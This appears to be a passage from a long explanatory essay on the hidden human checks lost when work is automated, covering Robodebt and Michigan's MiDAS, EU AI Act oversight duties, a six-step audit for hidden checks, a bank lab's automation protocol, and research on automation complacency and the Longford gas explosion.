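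Australians on benefits had to report their income every fortnight, and the tax office knew what they had earned over a year. Robodebt divided the yearly figure by 26 and compared the result with each fortnightly report. If the two differed, the system automatically raised a debt, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*.

A hypothetical casual worker earns $1,625 a fortnight for 16 fortnights, then loses her work and claims benefits for the remaining 10 fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is $600 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above $150.

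Her pay for the year is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income, her benefit should have been $425 lower each fortnight, so the system calculates a debt of $4,250 for the 10 fortnights. Both records are accurate, and she owes nothing. The error comes entirely from assuming that she earned the same amount all year.

The method gives the right answer for someone who earns $1,000 every fortnight. A department could therefore test it on people with steady jobs and find no fault. But people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing, and an average is least reliable for them.

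Robodebt began as a manual pilot in early 2015 and went through several versions, according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices, an average of about 2,200 a week over roughly four and a half years. The department skipped the payslips by averaging people's income. If an officer had needed three hours to get the payslips and work through each case, the department would have needed about 200 full-time officers for this alone.

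That left recipients to find the payslips themselves. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so a person who received a notice in 2016 might have needed payslips from a temporary job five years earlier, perhaps with an employer that no longer existed.

The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government collected over $750 million from 381,000 of them and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). The Royal Commission, an official inquiry that reported in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

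### The method and the missing officer

Robodebt had two separate faults. It used average income as proof of a debt, which social security law did not allow, and it raised debts without an officer looking at the case.

The first fault, the averaging, caused this worker's false debt, and putting the officer back would not have fixed it. If an officer had divided $26,000 by 26 and signed the result, the worker would still have received an unlawful demand for $4,250. Software with the worker's real pay for each fortnight could have found without an officer that she owed nothing.

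The missing officer matters more for how long the mistake lasted. An officer who rang employers for payslips would have repeatedly seen that the averages were wrong. People outside the department did see this. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals rejected averaging in numerous cases, and several oversight bodies held inquiries, yet the scheme carried on, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016. The government waited until November 2019 to say it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts. Detecting the error was evidently not enough, because the people who detected it could correct individual debts but could not stop the scheme.

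### Four things an officer could do

Much of the work that neither system did was looking for information that was not in the file. Each had a rule for proceeding without it. If a claimant did not answer a questionnaire, MiDAS made a finding of fraud, although the obvious next step was to find out whether the claimant had received it. Robodebt made up for missing payslips by dividing annual income into 26 equal fortnightly amounts.

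An officer could also *doubt a match that looked convincing*. The figures in these cases came from employers and the tax office, and they were often correct. To see the problem, an officer had to ask whether a weekly figure and half of a fortnightly one measured the same thing. This check is the easiest of the four to automate once somebody has thought of it, since software can add up two weeks of figures.

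MiDAS's questionnaires let people add a statement, as the Sixth Circuit pointed out. But certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, so the statement could have no effect on the result. A current language model could probably understand Martin's statement, but the agency would still have to let the model's reading of it change the decision.

Finally, an officer could *refuse to proceed* and leave the claimant alone if she decided that the file did not support an accusation. Michigan's collections staff heard from the people whose money they were taking but had no power to refuse. Refusal is not always right, and agencies have good reason to limit an officer's discretion, because one who is too trusting will let real fraud through. But a system that can only accuse, or wait for a reply that will lead to an accusation, cannot drop a case when the evidence is doubtful.

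### Does a signature bring the check back?

MiDAS's fraud questionnaires and determinations already carried Moffet-Massey's name under the words "authorized by", though she had not looked at the individual cases. After a scandal, an agency can easily go slightly further and have an officer open each case and click to approve it, without giving the officer the payslips, time to call anyone, or permission to say no.

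The number of reviews an agency completes does not show how carefully its staff checked each case. From January 2020 to December 2022, Michigan recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9 percent of them after a manual review, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news service that a think tank publishes. Those reviews may or may not have been careful. The agency also had about 800,000 fraud investigations open at the end of that period and had made no payments in nearly 80 percent of them. Some of the unpaid claims were presumably fraudulent, but others presumably came from people who were owed the money, and slow checking harms them.

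Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known argument against relying on such reviews. Green (2021, revised 2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human input. He found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

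Michigan's second group of cases shows the weakness of the word "solely". Staff had some part in all 28,000, so a ban on solely automated decisions might not have applied to any of them, even though the agency later overturned 47.5 percent of the reviewed cases.

Michigan also provides the best reply to Green. Agency reviewers looking at the same kind of case determined that 93 percent of the automatic findings were wrong. People could do the work, at least when they had a reason to doubt the computer and were free to overrule it. Their success may not carry over to routine work. By 2016 MiDAS was widely known to be in trouble, whereas an officer approving the output of a trusted system may check less and less, a problem called automation complacency. Overseers may also have too many cases and too little time, a point Green made to the Financial Times, according to the Ford School (2025).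 That is partly a staffing problem, which an agency can fix by paying for more staff.

Another reply is that people in government do more than catch errors. *The Automated State* (2024) lists critics' warnings about government AI, including that a state could enforce its rules so perfectly that it leaves too little room for empathy. On this view, an officer who waives a debt that a dying man really owes has done her job, though a study of accuracy would count the waiver as a mistake. This is a good reason to keep officers who have real discretion, but a weak reason to keep a step where someone only clicks to approve.

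Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead. The first stage looks very useful, because a trial on a few hundred casual workers would probably have stopped Robodebt. The second is less reassuring, because an elected government introduced Robodebt as a budget measure, expanded it in later budgets and kept it for almost three years after public criticism had become intense. Voters had not seen the kind of evidence Green wants, but evidence alone might not have stopped a government that expected to recover a lot of money.

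*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes keeping a "human in the loop" as the default safeguard in current American policy on government AI. The Royal Commission recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review and, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. An expert who saw "divide by 26" in a published rule could have objected before the first letter went out.

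### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act requires more than a signature. It regulates "high-risk" AI systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, and two of its articles cover the people who oversee these systems.

The European Commission's *Article 14* is mostly about design. It requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law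 can waive this for police and border work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious enough risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

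The word "authority" would have mattered to Michigan's collections staff, and the duty to suspend might have ended Robodebt after the first tribunal rulings. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to establish that the oversight works. It is also debatable whether these two systems would count as AI. Robodebt's division by 26 is just arithmetic, but MiDAS's decision trees might count as expert or knowledge-based systems, which are on a list of technologies in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act.

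None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists individually, such as benefits. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), moved that date to 2 December 2027. The duties now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The stated reasons for the delay were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

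Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A European benefits agency that starts using a high-risk system in December 2026 and does not change its design could therefore run it for more than three and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 apply, longer than the 22 months in which MiDAS made its automatic fraud findings.

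## How to find and value hidden checks before removing a role

Michigan's agency learned how often its software was wrong only after the errors had caused harm. An employer can learn much of this before it removes anyone. It needs to know how many mistakes the automation makes and how many mistakes people now catch. The vendor will usually have a figure for the automation's mistakes, but employers rarely have one for the mistakes their workers catch.

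### Half the mistakes, 2.5 times the damage

Suppose a firm handles 10,000 invoices a year. Its staff make 400 *first-pass errors*, which are mistakes made before anyone checks the work. Colleagues catch 80 percent of them, so 80 escape. The firm then replaces the staff with an AI system that makes 200 first-pass errors, and also cuts the colleagues who caught mistakes. All 200 errors now escape, which is 2.5 times as many as before, even though first-pass errors have halved.

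The seller could truthfully call this system twice as accurate as the staff. But colleagues let through only one of every five mistakes the staff made, so with nobody checking it, the system would have to be five times as accurate as the staff to match the old process. If people make E errors and colleagues catch a share c of them, unchecked software has to make fewer than E × (1 − c) errors to do better.

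Automation can still be a good decision even if more errors get through. Suppose the old process costs £3 an invoice including the checks, the AI costs 50p, and a colleague can check the AI's work for £1.

| Process | Escaped errors | Running cost | Total at £50 per escaped error | Total at £500 per escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with colleagues checking | 80 | £30,000 | £34,000 | £70,000 |
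| AI alone | 200 | £5,000 | £15,000 | £105,000 |
| AI, with colleagues checking | 40 | £15,000 | £17,000 | £35,000 |

If each uncaught error costs £50, AI alone is the cheapest choice. The firm saves £19,000 even after paying for 120 more errors than before. Once an uncaught error costs more than £62.50, having colleagues check the AI is cheaper than using AI alone. Above about £208, AI alone costs more than the old process did.

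The last row assumes that colleagues catch 80 percent of the AI's mistakes too. They may catch fewer, because those mistakes may look different from human ones and automation complacency may set in. If they catch only 30 percent, 140 errors escape, and the old process becomes the cheapest of the three once an escaped error costs more than £250.

An average cost can also mislead. Suppose 199 of the AI's errors cost £50 each, and the last one sends £40,000 to a fraudster whom a colleague would have stopped. AI alone would then cost nearly £55,000, compared with £34,000 for the old process. The firm therefore has to find out which errors its people catch, as well as how many.

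### Six kinds of hidden check

The earlier cases suggest six kinds of hidden oversight, which leave different traces.

| Kind of check | Earlier case | Where an employer might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what nobody asked about | The collapsed lung that models left out of a report on a nodule | Remarks and messages about other people's work |
| Interpreting a record | The Michigan claimant whose fortnightly pay looked like hidden income | Mismatches that somebody closed without taking action |
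| Finding missing information | The payslips that Robodebt replaced with an average | Phone calls and requests for documents |
| Making exceptions | Klarna staff's power to waive a fee or write off a balance | Overrides and write-offs |
| Stopping the process | The staff warnings that led Michigan to switch off automatic fraud findings | Holds, and emails to managers |
| Remembering past failures | Ford's veteran engineers | Interviews, since memories seldom leave a record |

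Separating the different kinds of hidden checks helps because they need different replacements. A new software rule may cover a past failure that a worker remembers, but a worker who could stop the process needs a successor with the same authority.

Najafi Ghezeljeh, Ashghali Farahani and Kafami Ladani (2023), in *Attempting to protect self and patient*, interviewed 20 nurses and nursing managers about how intensive care nurses recover from errors. They found five strategies, including analysing the error, reducing its effects and deciding who should correct it. Employers can easily overlook the last of these. A worker who notices a problem also needs someone to tell, and a firm may keep that worker but cut the person they would have told.

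### A procedure from dangerous industries

In 1992 a fire during the cleaning of a vessel killed five employees at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England. The company had recently reorganised, and inexperienced team leaders had planned the job under an overworked manager. *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, a 2003 guidance sheet from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the accident and warns that employers often analyse changes in staffing less thoroughly than changes in equipment. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* still lists the sheet as core guidance for major hazard sites.

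Offices rarely take this much care. Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, told Bussewitz that organisations spend too little time finding out where people add value in a process. According to *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (2026), AI agents designed without this knowledge can work correctly in ideal cases but fail in real ones.

An office can combine HSE's advice with methods from medicine and from research on expertise. There is some evidence for the individual steps below, but little on how well the whole sequence works.

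### Step 1: watch the work

An observer sits with the staff and lists what they do. HSE says such a list should include communication, paperwork and any emergency duties, even if these are not part of someone's daily work. The observer should ask workers to think aloud, and note each time they pause, open a second file or ask a colleague something. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists thinking aloud among the methods of cognitive task analysis, the systematic study of the thinking behind skilled work.

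An observer will probably miss rare events. If a certain kind of fraud turns up once a year, someone who watches for four weeks has about an 8 percent chance of seeing it. Many decisions also have no outward sign. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis* explains that researchers developed cognitive task analysis partly to capture them. People may also keep to the official procedure while somebody is watching.

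### Step 2: ask about real rescues

If a manager asks "What do you check?", the worker will probably recite the procedure. Questions about a specific occasion work better, such as "When did you last stop something from going out?", "What did you see first?" and "What would a new colleague have done with the same file?" *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* suggests measuring tacit knowledge by recording people's work and using interview methods that Klein and colleagues described in 1989.

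Interviewers should also ask about errors that colleagues caught. Hospital staff interviewed about an electronic prescribing system readily described errors that "could" happen and other people's near misses. The interviews identified the same types of error as a more expensive review of records, according to *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, but did not show how often each type happened.

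Workers may also keep quiet on purpose. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) surveyed 1,039 American workers, and over 80 percent said they knew things about dealing with clients and managing projects that their employer's documents didn't cover. Some watched a video explaining that employers can train AI on records of their work, while others watched a similar video that left this out. The first group was more likely to say they would withhold documentation, and about 6 percent less willing to share useful information from their private messages or AI prompts. The paper is a preliminary draft and mostly measures what people said they would do.

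In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked 61 professionals to handle a simulated problem from their own field, such as an employee's private complaint about a manager, and then to decide whether an organisation could reuse what they knew. Thirty of 31 agreed when the users would be other professionals, and a smaller majority, 23 of 30, agreed when the users would be AI systems. The sample is too small to estimate the gap precisely. The study also put no one's job at risk, whereas a clerk whose role is under review has a much stronger reason to stay silent or exaggerate.

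An employer could promise before the interviews that nobody will lose pay or position because of their answers. Rewards might also help. Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2026) registered a trial, *Creating AI Coworkers*, at a consulting firm that planned to invite about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of the roughly 300 teams could earn recognition and better career prospects for taking part. The researchers have not reported results.

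### Step 3: search the logs

Logs can show how often people step in. Useful traces include overrides, payments on hold, reopened cases, and informal messages such as "Have you seen this one?" If staff already use an AI assistant, its log may hold both the AI's answer and the worker's correction, which is close to a direct record of a person catching a problem. Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, give the example of a support worker who replaces an unsuitable answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. They also warn that workers withhold knowledge when they expect their employer to use it against them, so an employer that secretly searches messages may find much less in them next time.

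Even logs kept honestly miss most catches. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* describes a survey of 2,200 operating-room nurses in China. In the past year, 70.5 percent had seen at least one near miss, most often a wrong count of instruments, sponges or needles. Only 30.8 percent of those nurses had formally reported one. The nurses gave their numbers in ranges, such as two to five. The midpoints of those ranges add up to about 6,500 near misses seen and about 1,260 reported, or roughly a fifth. Several nurses may have seen the same event, so the share of events that reached the log could be higher.

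Lee (2021), in *Understanding nurses’ experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, interviewed nine nurses and found that they often failed to recognise near misses or were confused about the reporting system. Researchers' counts also vary widely. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* cites earlier findings that critical care nurses recovered from one error a week to two per eight-hour shift, a tenfold difference for a nurse who works five shifts a week. A firm should therefore define what counts as a catch before it starts measuring.

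Since logs seldom give the reason for a hold, the firm can draw 50 holds at random and ask the people who placed them.

### Step 4: trace who relies on the role

HSE advises employers to compare the old organisation with the planned one, person by person, and look for tasks that nobody will inherit. To find informal tasks, the firm has to ask around, for example about whom other departments ring when a payment looks wrong. It can also check what piled up and who complained during the worker's last long holiday. Location can matter too. The Energy Institute's *Managing major accident hazard risks (people, plant and environment) during organisational change* notes that moving specialists away from a site limits local collaboration, even though they keep their jobs.

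This step misses people who benefit from a check without knowing about it. A manager who always receives accurate figures may not know that somebody corrects them first.

A study of airline crews shows how thorough such tracing can be. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, studied this for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). They worked through in-flight scenarios, from a fuel leak to a sick passenger, and considered what would change if the second pilot were away. They also used a large survey and two simulator experiments.

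In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport. Nobody corrected it until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Many scenarios involved cross-checking like this, and the project found no technology or procedure that made up for its loss.

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet show that flying without the second pilot would be as safe as flying with both. This is weaker than showing that the change is dangerous. The manufacturers had not shared the details of their planned systems, and EASA limited the conclusion to current cockpit designs. But the question was about equal safety, so supporters of the change had to supply the evidence, whereas in most offices the worker has to show that she is needed.

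### Step 5: run the AI alongside the staff

The AI now processes every live case, but its decisions have no effect and staff cannot see them. Hospitals call this a silent trial or shadow mode. Afterwards, staff review a random sample of the AI's decisions and record which they would have stopped, and why. Planting known errors in the sample gives a more reliable estimate of the share of errors staff catch.

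*The silent trial* shows why an AI developer's own test is not enough. A team built a model to predict which infants had a kidney swollen by an obstruction. The model had scored 0.90 earlier but scored 0.50 on live cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The team found that the patients' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases. The trial revealed the failure before the model could affect patients' care, and it helped the team fix the model.

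Staff who see the AI's answer first may simply agree with it. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a 2026 evaluation that avoided this by hiding the AI's output from radiologists and reviewing it later.

But hidden output cannot show how people will behave once the AI's decisions count. Staff may become less careful, and fraudsters may learn what the system lets through. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials as preparation for experiments such as randomised trials, which can measure the effect on patients. Parallel runs can also miss rare errors. If the £40,000 fraud occurs once in 10,000 invoices, a run of 3,000 invoices has about a 74 percent chance of missing it.

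### Step 6: cut in stages that can be undone

HSE tells employers to start measuring before the change, phase it in, set criteria for going live, and be ready to reverse it. The invented firm could begin by leaving the AI's decisions unchecked for a random third of its suppliers. The colleagues who used to check those invoices would do other work in the freed time, but keep their jobs and system access. The remaining suppliers would serve as a comparison.

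The firm should write its stopping rule before it has any results to defend. The old process let through 8 errors per 1,000 invoices, so the firm could decide to restore the checks if it finds more than 12 errors in the first 1,000 unchecked invoices, or if any single wrong payment exceeds £10,000. The first condition has about a 6 percent chance of raising a false alarm if the true rate is still 8, and about a 96 percent chance of catching the increase if the rate has risen to 20, as in the example.

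These odds hold only if the firm finds the escaped errors, for instance by comparing payments with the suppliers' own statements.

Slow damage may not show until after the trial, so HSE recommends planning a further review for six months to a year after the change. Colleagues may also keep helping with the "unchecked" invoices out of habit, which would make the AI look better than it is. A stage can be undone only while the people who did the checking are still available and able to do it.

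Few firms will follow all six steps for one part-time job, and HSE says the effort should be proportionate to the hazard. If mistakes do little harm and are noticed within days, a firm could reasonably go straight to a short trial.

### Santander's five gates

Another approach is to score each role. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica published a protocol for this in *When Not to Automate* (July 2026). They work at Santander AI Lab, part of the Spanish bank, but the protocol is not the bank's official policy. A role goes through five gates in order, and the process ends at the first one it fails.

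| Gate | The role passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | Automation brings a net benefit of at least 15% | Keep the human role |
| 2. Loss of tacit knowledge | The risk score is below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 3. Loss of resilience | The risk score is below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 4. Regulatory exposure | The risk score is below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
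| 5. Loss of trust and morale | The risk score is below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |
| Final check | The weighted average of the four risk scores is below 0.60 | AI does the work and a person supervises |

The final check is stricter so that it can catch a role that only just passes several gates. The score for tacit knowledge is

risk = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

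Each term runs from 0 to 1. Codifiability falls if the role needs expert judgement, has many exceptions or is poorly documented. Irreversibility rises with the experience and training the role requires, and is higher if only a few people have the knowledge. Criticality depends on how serious an error is and how many other tasks rely on the role.

In one of the paper's examples, senior architects approve major design decisions. Exceptions make up 80 percent of their cases, and the documents are out of date. The work takes ten years of context that only a handful of people have, and an error could be critical. The role scores 0.80, so it fails the second gate and the firm keeps it. Another role, which needs five years of experience, has a codifiability of 0.41, an irreversibility of 0.44 and a criticality of 0.64. Its score is 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.3 × 0.64, or about 0.56, so it passes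 the gate.

These numbers have little evidence behind them so far. The weights and thresholds come from a consensus among the lab's own staff, and the example roles are stylised. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues acknowledge this. They have no validation results yet and have not measured whether two analysts would describe the same role in the same way. They did find that the thresholds could rise by at least 14 percent without changing the result for any of their four main examples, but that doesn't help if the description of the role is wrong.

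In their invoice clerk example, invoice entry scores 0.00 for tacit knowledge because the profile assumes complete documents and no expert judgement. A score that low also requires that there be no exceptions, but an audit is supposed to find out whether there are any. Counting the 4 percent of invoices with errors as exceptions would raise the score by less than 0.01, even though those invoices contain every mistake that the colleagues catch.

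One part of the resilience score seems to be backwards. The gate is meant to measure what a firm loses by automating a role, and the firm loses more if the person in that role was spotting new kinds of threat. Yet a role that detects new threats gets a risk score about 0.17 lower on the final scale than one that does not, perhaps because a process that already misses them is considered fragile. The difference could change a decision, since the paper's incident triage role fails this gate by only 0.12.

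The protocol also gives a warning when automation takes over at least 80 percent of the working time in a process, unless regulation requires a person at some step. A legally required signature would prevent the warning even if the person signing only clicks to approve.

The escaped-error calculation fits best in the first gate. By default, that gate counts only direct savings, and the invented firm passes easily because its cost per invoice falls by 83 percent. However, the protocol lets a firm include other costs if it names and quantifies them. If each escaped error costs £500, AI alone costs 50 percent more than the old process and fails the gate.

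Used this way, the protocol gives managers good questions to answer in writing before they decide. Its scores do not yet deserve much weight, and Rodríguez Arias and colleagues warn that an institution could adjust the settings to justify a cut it already wanted to make.

### Telling a useful check from a wasteful one

These audits ask people whether their own jobs matter, and managers may reasonably worry that people will naturally say yes. HSE accepts that emotions and agendas make such discussions difficult, but it warns employers not to miss serious issues hidden among ordinary complaints. It recommends independent reviewers, partly because managers also lose their objectivity when they are enthusiastic about a plan or short of money. The reviewer can ask for evidence of each claimed rescue, such as a date, a file, and an account of what would have happened otherwise.

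The manager may also be right that some hidden work is waste, such as chasing a signature nobody reads. Other hidden work makes up for a bad process. Chasing the records lost in Michigan's faulty data import would have been work of this kind.

A firm can test in two stages whether a check is needed. First it fixes the most common cause of the errors and counts how many the check still catches. If the check stops catching errors, it was making up for a bad process. If it still catches some, the firm suspends the check on a random sample of cases and looks for errors that go uncaught. If there are none, the check is probably unnecessary, perhaps because somebody else catches the same errors later.

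Suppose 300 of the 400 errors in the invoice example come from an order form on which two product codes look alike, and the form also causes 150 of the AI's 200 errors. After the firm redesigns the form, people make 100 errors, of which 20 escape, and the AI makes 50, all of which escape. The AI still lets through 2.5 times as many errors as the old process, but the difference has fallen from 120 errors to 30. An escaped error would now have to cost about £833, instead of £208, before AI alone became more expensive than the old process. Fixing the form therefore makes the case for automation much stronger.

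The test doesn't work for checks against rare disasters. A check on changed bank details, for example, may catch nothing for years and still be worth making. For these checks, the firm has to compare the cost of the check with the size of the loss. Ten minutes a week at £20 an hour comes to about £170 a year, so the check would pay for itself if it stopped one £40,000 fraud every 200 years.

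## Monitoring automation and staffing for abnormal conditions

A check that stops one large fraud in 200 years is worth making only if somebody is still paying attention when the fraud happens. Many firms plan to leave routine work to software and keep a few people to watch it. They must take over in an *abnormal condition*, a state outside routine operation in which people must diagnose a problem and act. Chemical plants, power stations and aircraft have relied on people in this way for decades, so there is much evidence about how well it works.

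### What automation leaves for the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating a plant can make the human part of running it harder. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who sees the operator as unreliable and automates as many tasks as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest ones, and they are left to the operator without regard to whether people do them well.

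One of them is taking over when the automation fails. A controller might keep a tank at 80 degrees for five years and then break down. When the operator ran the tank by hand, he made one or two small adjustments and let the temperature settle. Now, out of practice, he turns the heat up too far, then cuts it back too far, and the temperature swings. He can't tell whether the fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. He also needs more skill than on an ordinary day, because something has already gone wrong.

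The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too, since people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge mentioned a worry that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would never have.

Even a highly skilled operator needs to know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. In an emergency, an operator who has only been watching must act before getting that feel.

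A person monitoring a computer can't check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, because the firm installed it to take more into account than a person can, and to do so faster. The person can only judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make those decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

Bainbridge called this task impossible. That seems right for checking every step, but checking a result can be much easier than producing it. The accounts clerk in the earlier example didn't need to follow the software's calculations to see that a supplier was about to receive the same payment twice. Bainbridge's argument is strongest when a bad result looks just like a good one.

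She also discussed remedies, and was frank about their limits.

| Problem | Remedy | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| People stop noticing rare events | Automatic alarms, with further alarms in case those fail | Too many flashing lights confuse people |
| Skill fades | A short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator | Nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of |
| The operator has no current picture | Shut the process down automatically | An aircraft cannot stop in the air |
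| The computer works too fast to follow | Make it decide at a pace and by methods that a person can follow | This may be less efficient |

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If the tank starts to lose heat, the controller adds more, and the temperature stays at 80 degrees until the heater reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual corrections and to fail obviously. She was sceptical of making operators keep a written log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

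She concludes that the most reliable systems, which seem to need people least, may need the most spending on training, a problem for anyone hoping to save money. Operators get plenty of practice when automation often needs help, but less when it rarely does.

Bainbridge also thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extend this point to procedures and design, which they say work only because people adapt them to conditions nobody foresaw. They cite two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which pilots faced software that nobody had told them about. The example better supports the narrower conclusion that those pilots needed to know the software existed before their ability to adapt could help them.

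### Experiments on watching and taking over

Bainbridge based her claim about attention on the work of the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who had studied the problem of wartime radar operators watching for faint signals. His volunteers watched a pointer that moved around a blank clock face in small, regular steps. About a dozen times every half hour, the pointer made a double step, which they had to report. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that.

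Bainbridge concluded that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That overstates a drop in detection of around ten percentage points. Still, a one-in-four chance of a miss is too high for a plant that depends on someone noticing a single warning.

Control room operators also have more to do than people watching a blank clock. Brabazon and Conlin (2001), in *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations*, reviewed research on real operators. One group found that operators rearrange their sources of information and schedule other jobs so that monitoring does not suffer. Another set out to compare shift schedules but found that interruptions and other features of the control room affected performance more than shift work or time on the task did. An operator can therefore miss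 a warning because of too much activity as well as too little.

In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people supervise automation while doing other work. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the volunteers had to step in. They caught about 33 percent of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when it kept changing between high and low.

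This is the classic demonstration of automation complacency. A further experiment suggests that the cause is divided attention rather than the laziness the name implies. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch were good at catching the faults the automation missed, even when its reliability was constant. Those with three tasks seem to have shifted attention away from the one that appeared to be going well. A manager who asks a supervisor to watch an AI system and also answer the phone should expect the same.

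In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people take over when automation fails. Participants chose routes in a navigation task at one of five levels of automation, from none to full, and then the system failed. Those who had worked under full automation decided more slowly and understood the situation less well, even though the information had been in front of them. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels. This suggests that people keep a more current understanding of a situation when they take part in decisions than when they only watch a screen.

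Later work by Endsley and Kaber, which Brabazon and Conlin summarise, found that the division of labour matters as well as the amount of automation. In normal operation, results were best when a person came up with the options and the computer carried them out. People did worse when the computer helped with the thinking. Many AI agents reverse this arrangement by proposing a plan for a person to approve. The old experiments can't show whether that is a mistake today, because current AI systems may produce far better options than 1990s software could. But they suggest that the person approving a plan will understand it less well than someone who made it.

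### Longford: the engineers in Melbourne

Operators also need someone to call when something goes wrong. In 1992, the oil company Esso moved its engineers from the Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia, to Melbourne (Clarke, 2000, *Longford Royal Commission into the Explosion and Fire on 25 September 1998*). Each 12-hour shift had one supervisor. From 1993 to 1997, Esso also changed the roles of operations and maintenance staff, and operators took on more troubleshooting.

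According to the Lloyd's Market Association (2025), the move meant that operators lost easy access to engineering knowledge, while engineers came to understand less about the plant's operation and about problems that staff were living with but not fixing.

On 25 September 1998, warm oil stopped flowing through part of the plant. Equipment that was normally hot became so cold that ice formed on it. Steel can turn brittle at low temperatures, and a vessel fractured at about 12:26 p.m. The explosion that followed killed two employees and seriously injured eight. The loss of gas affected 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses, according to the Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998*.

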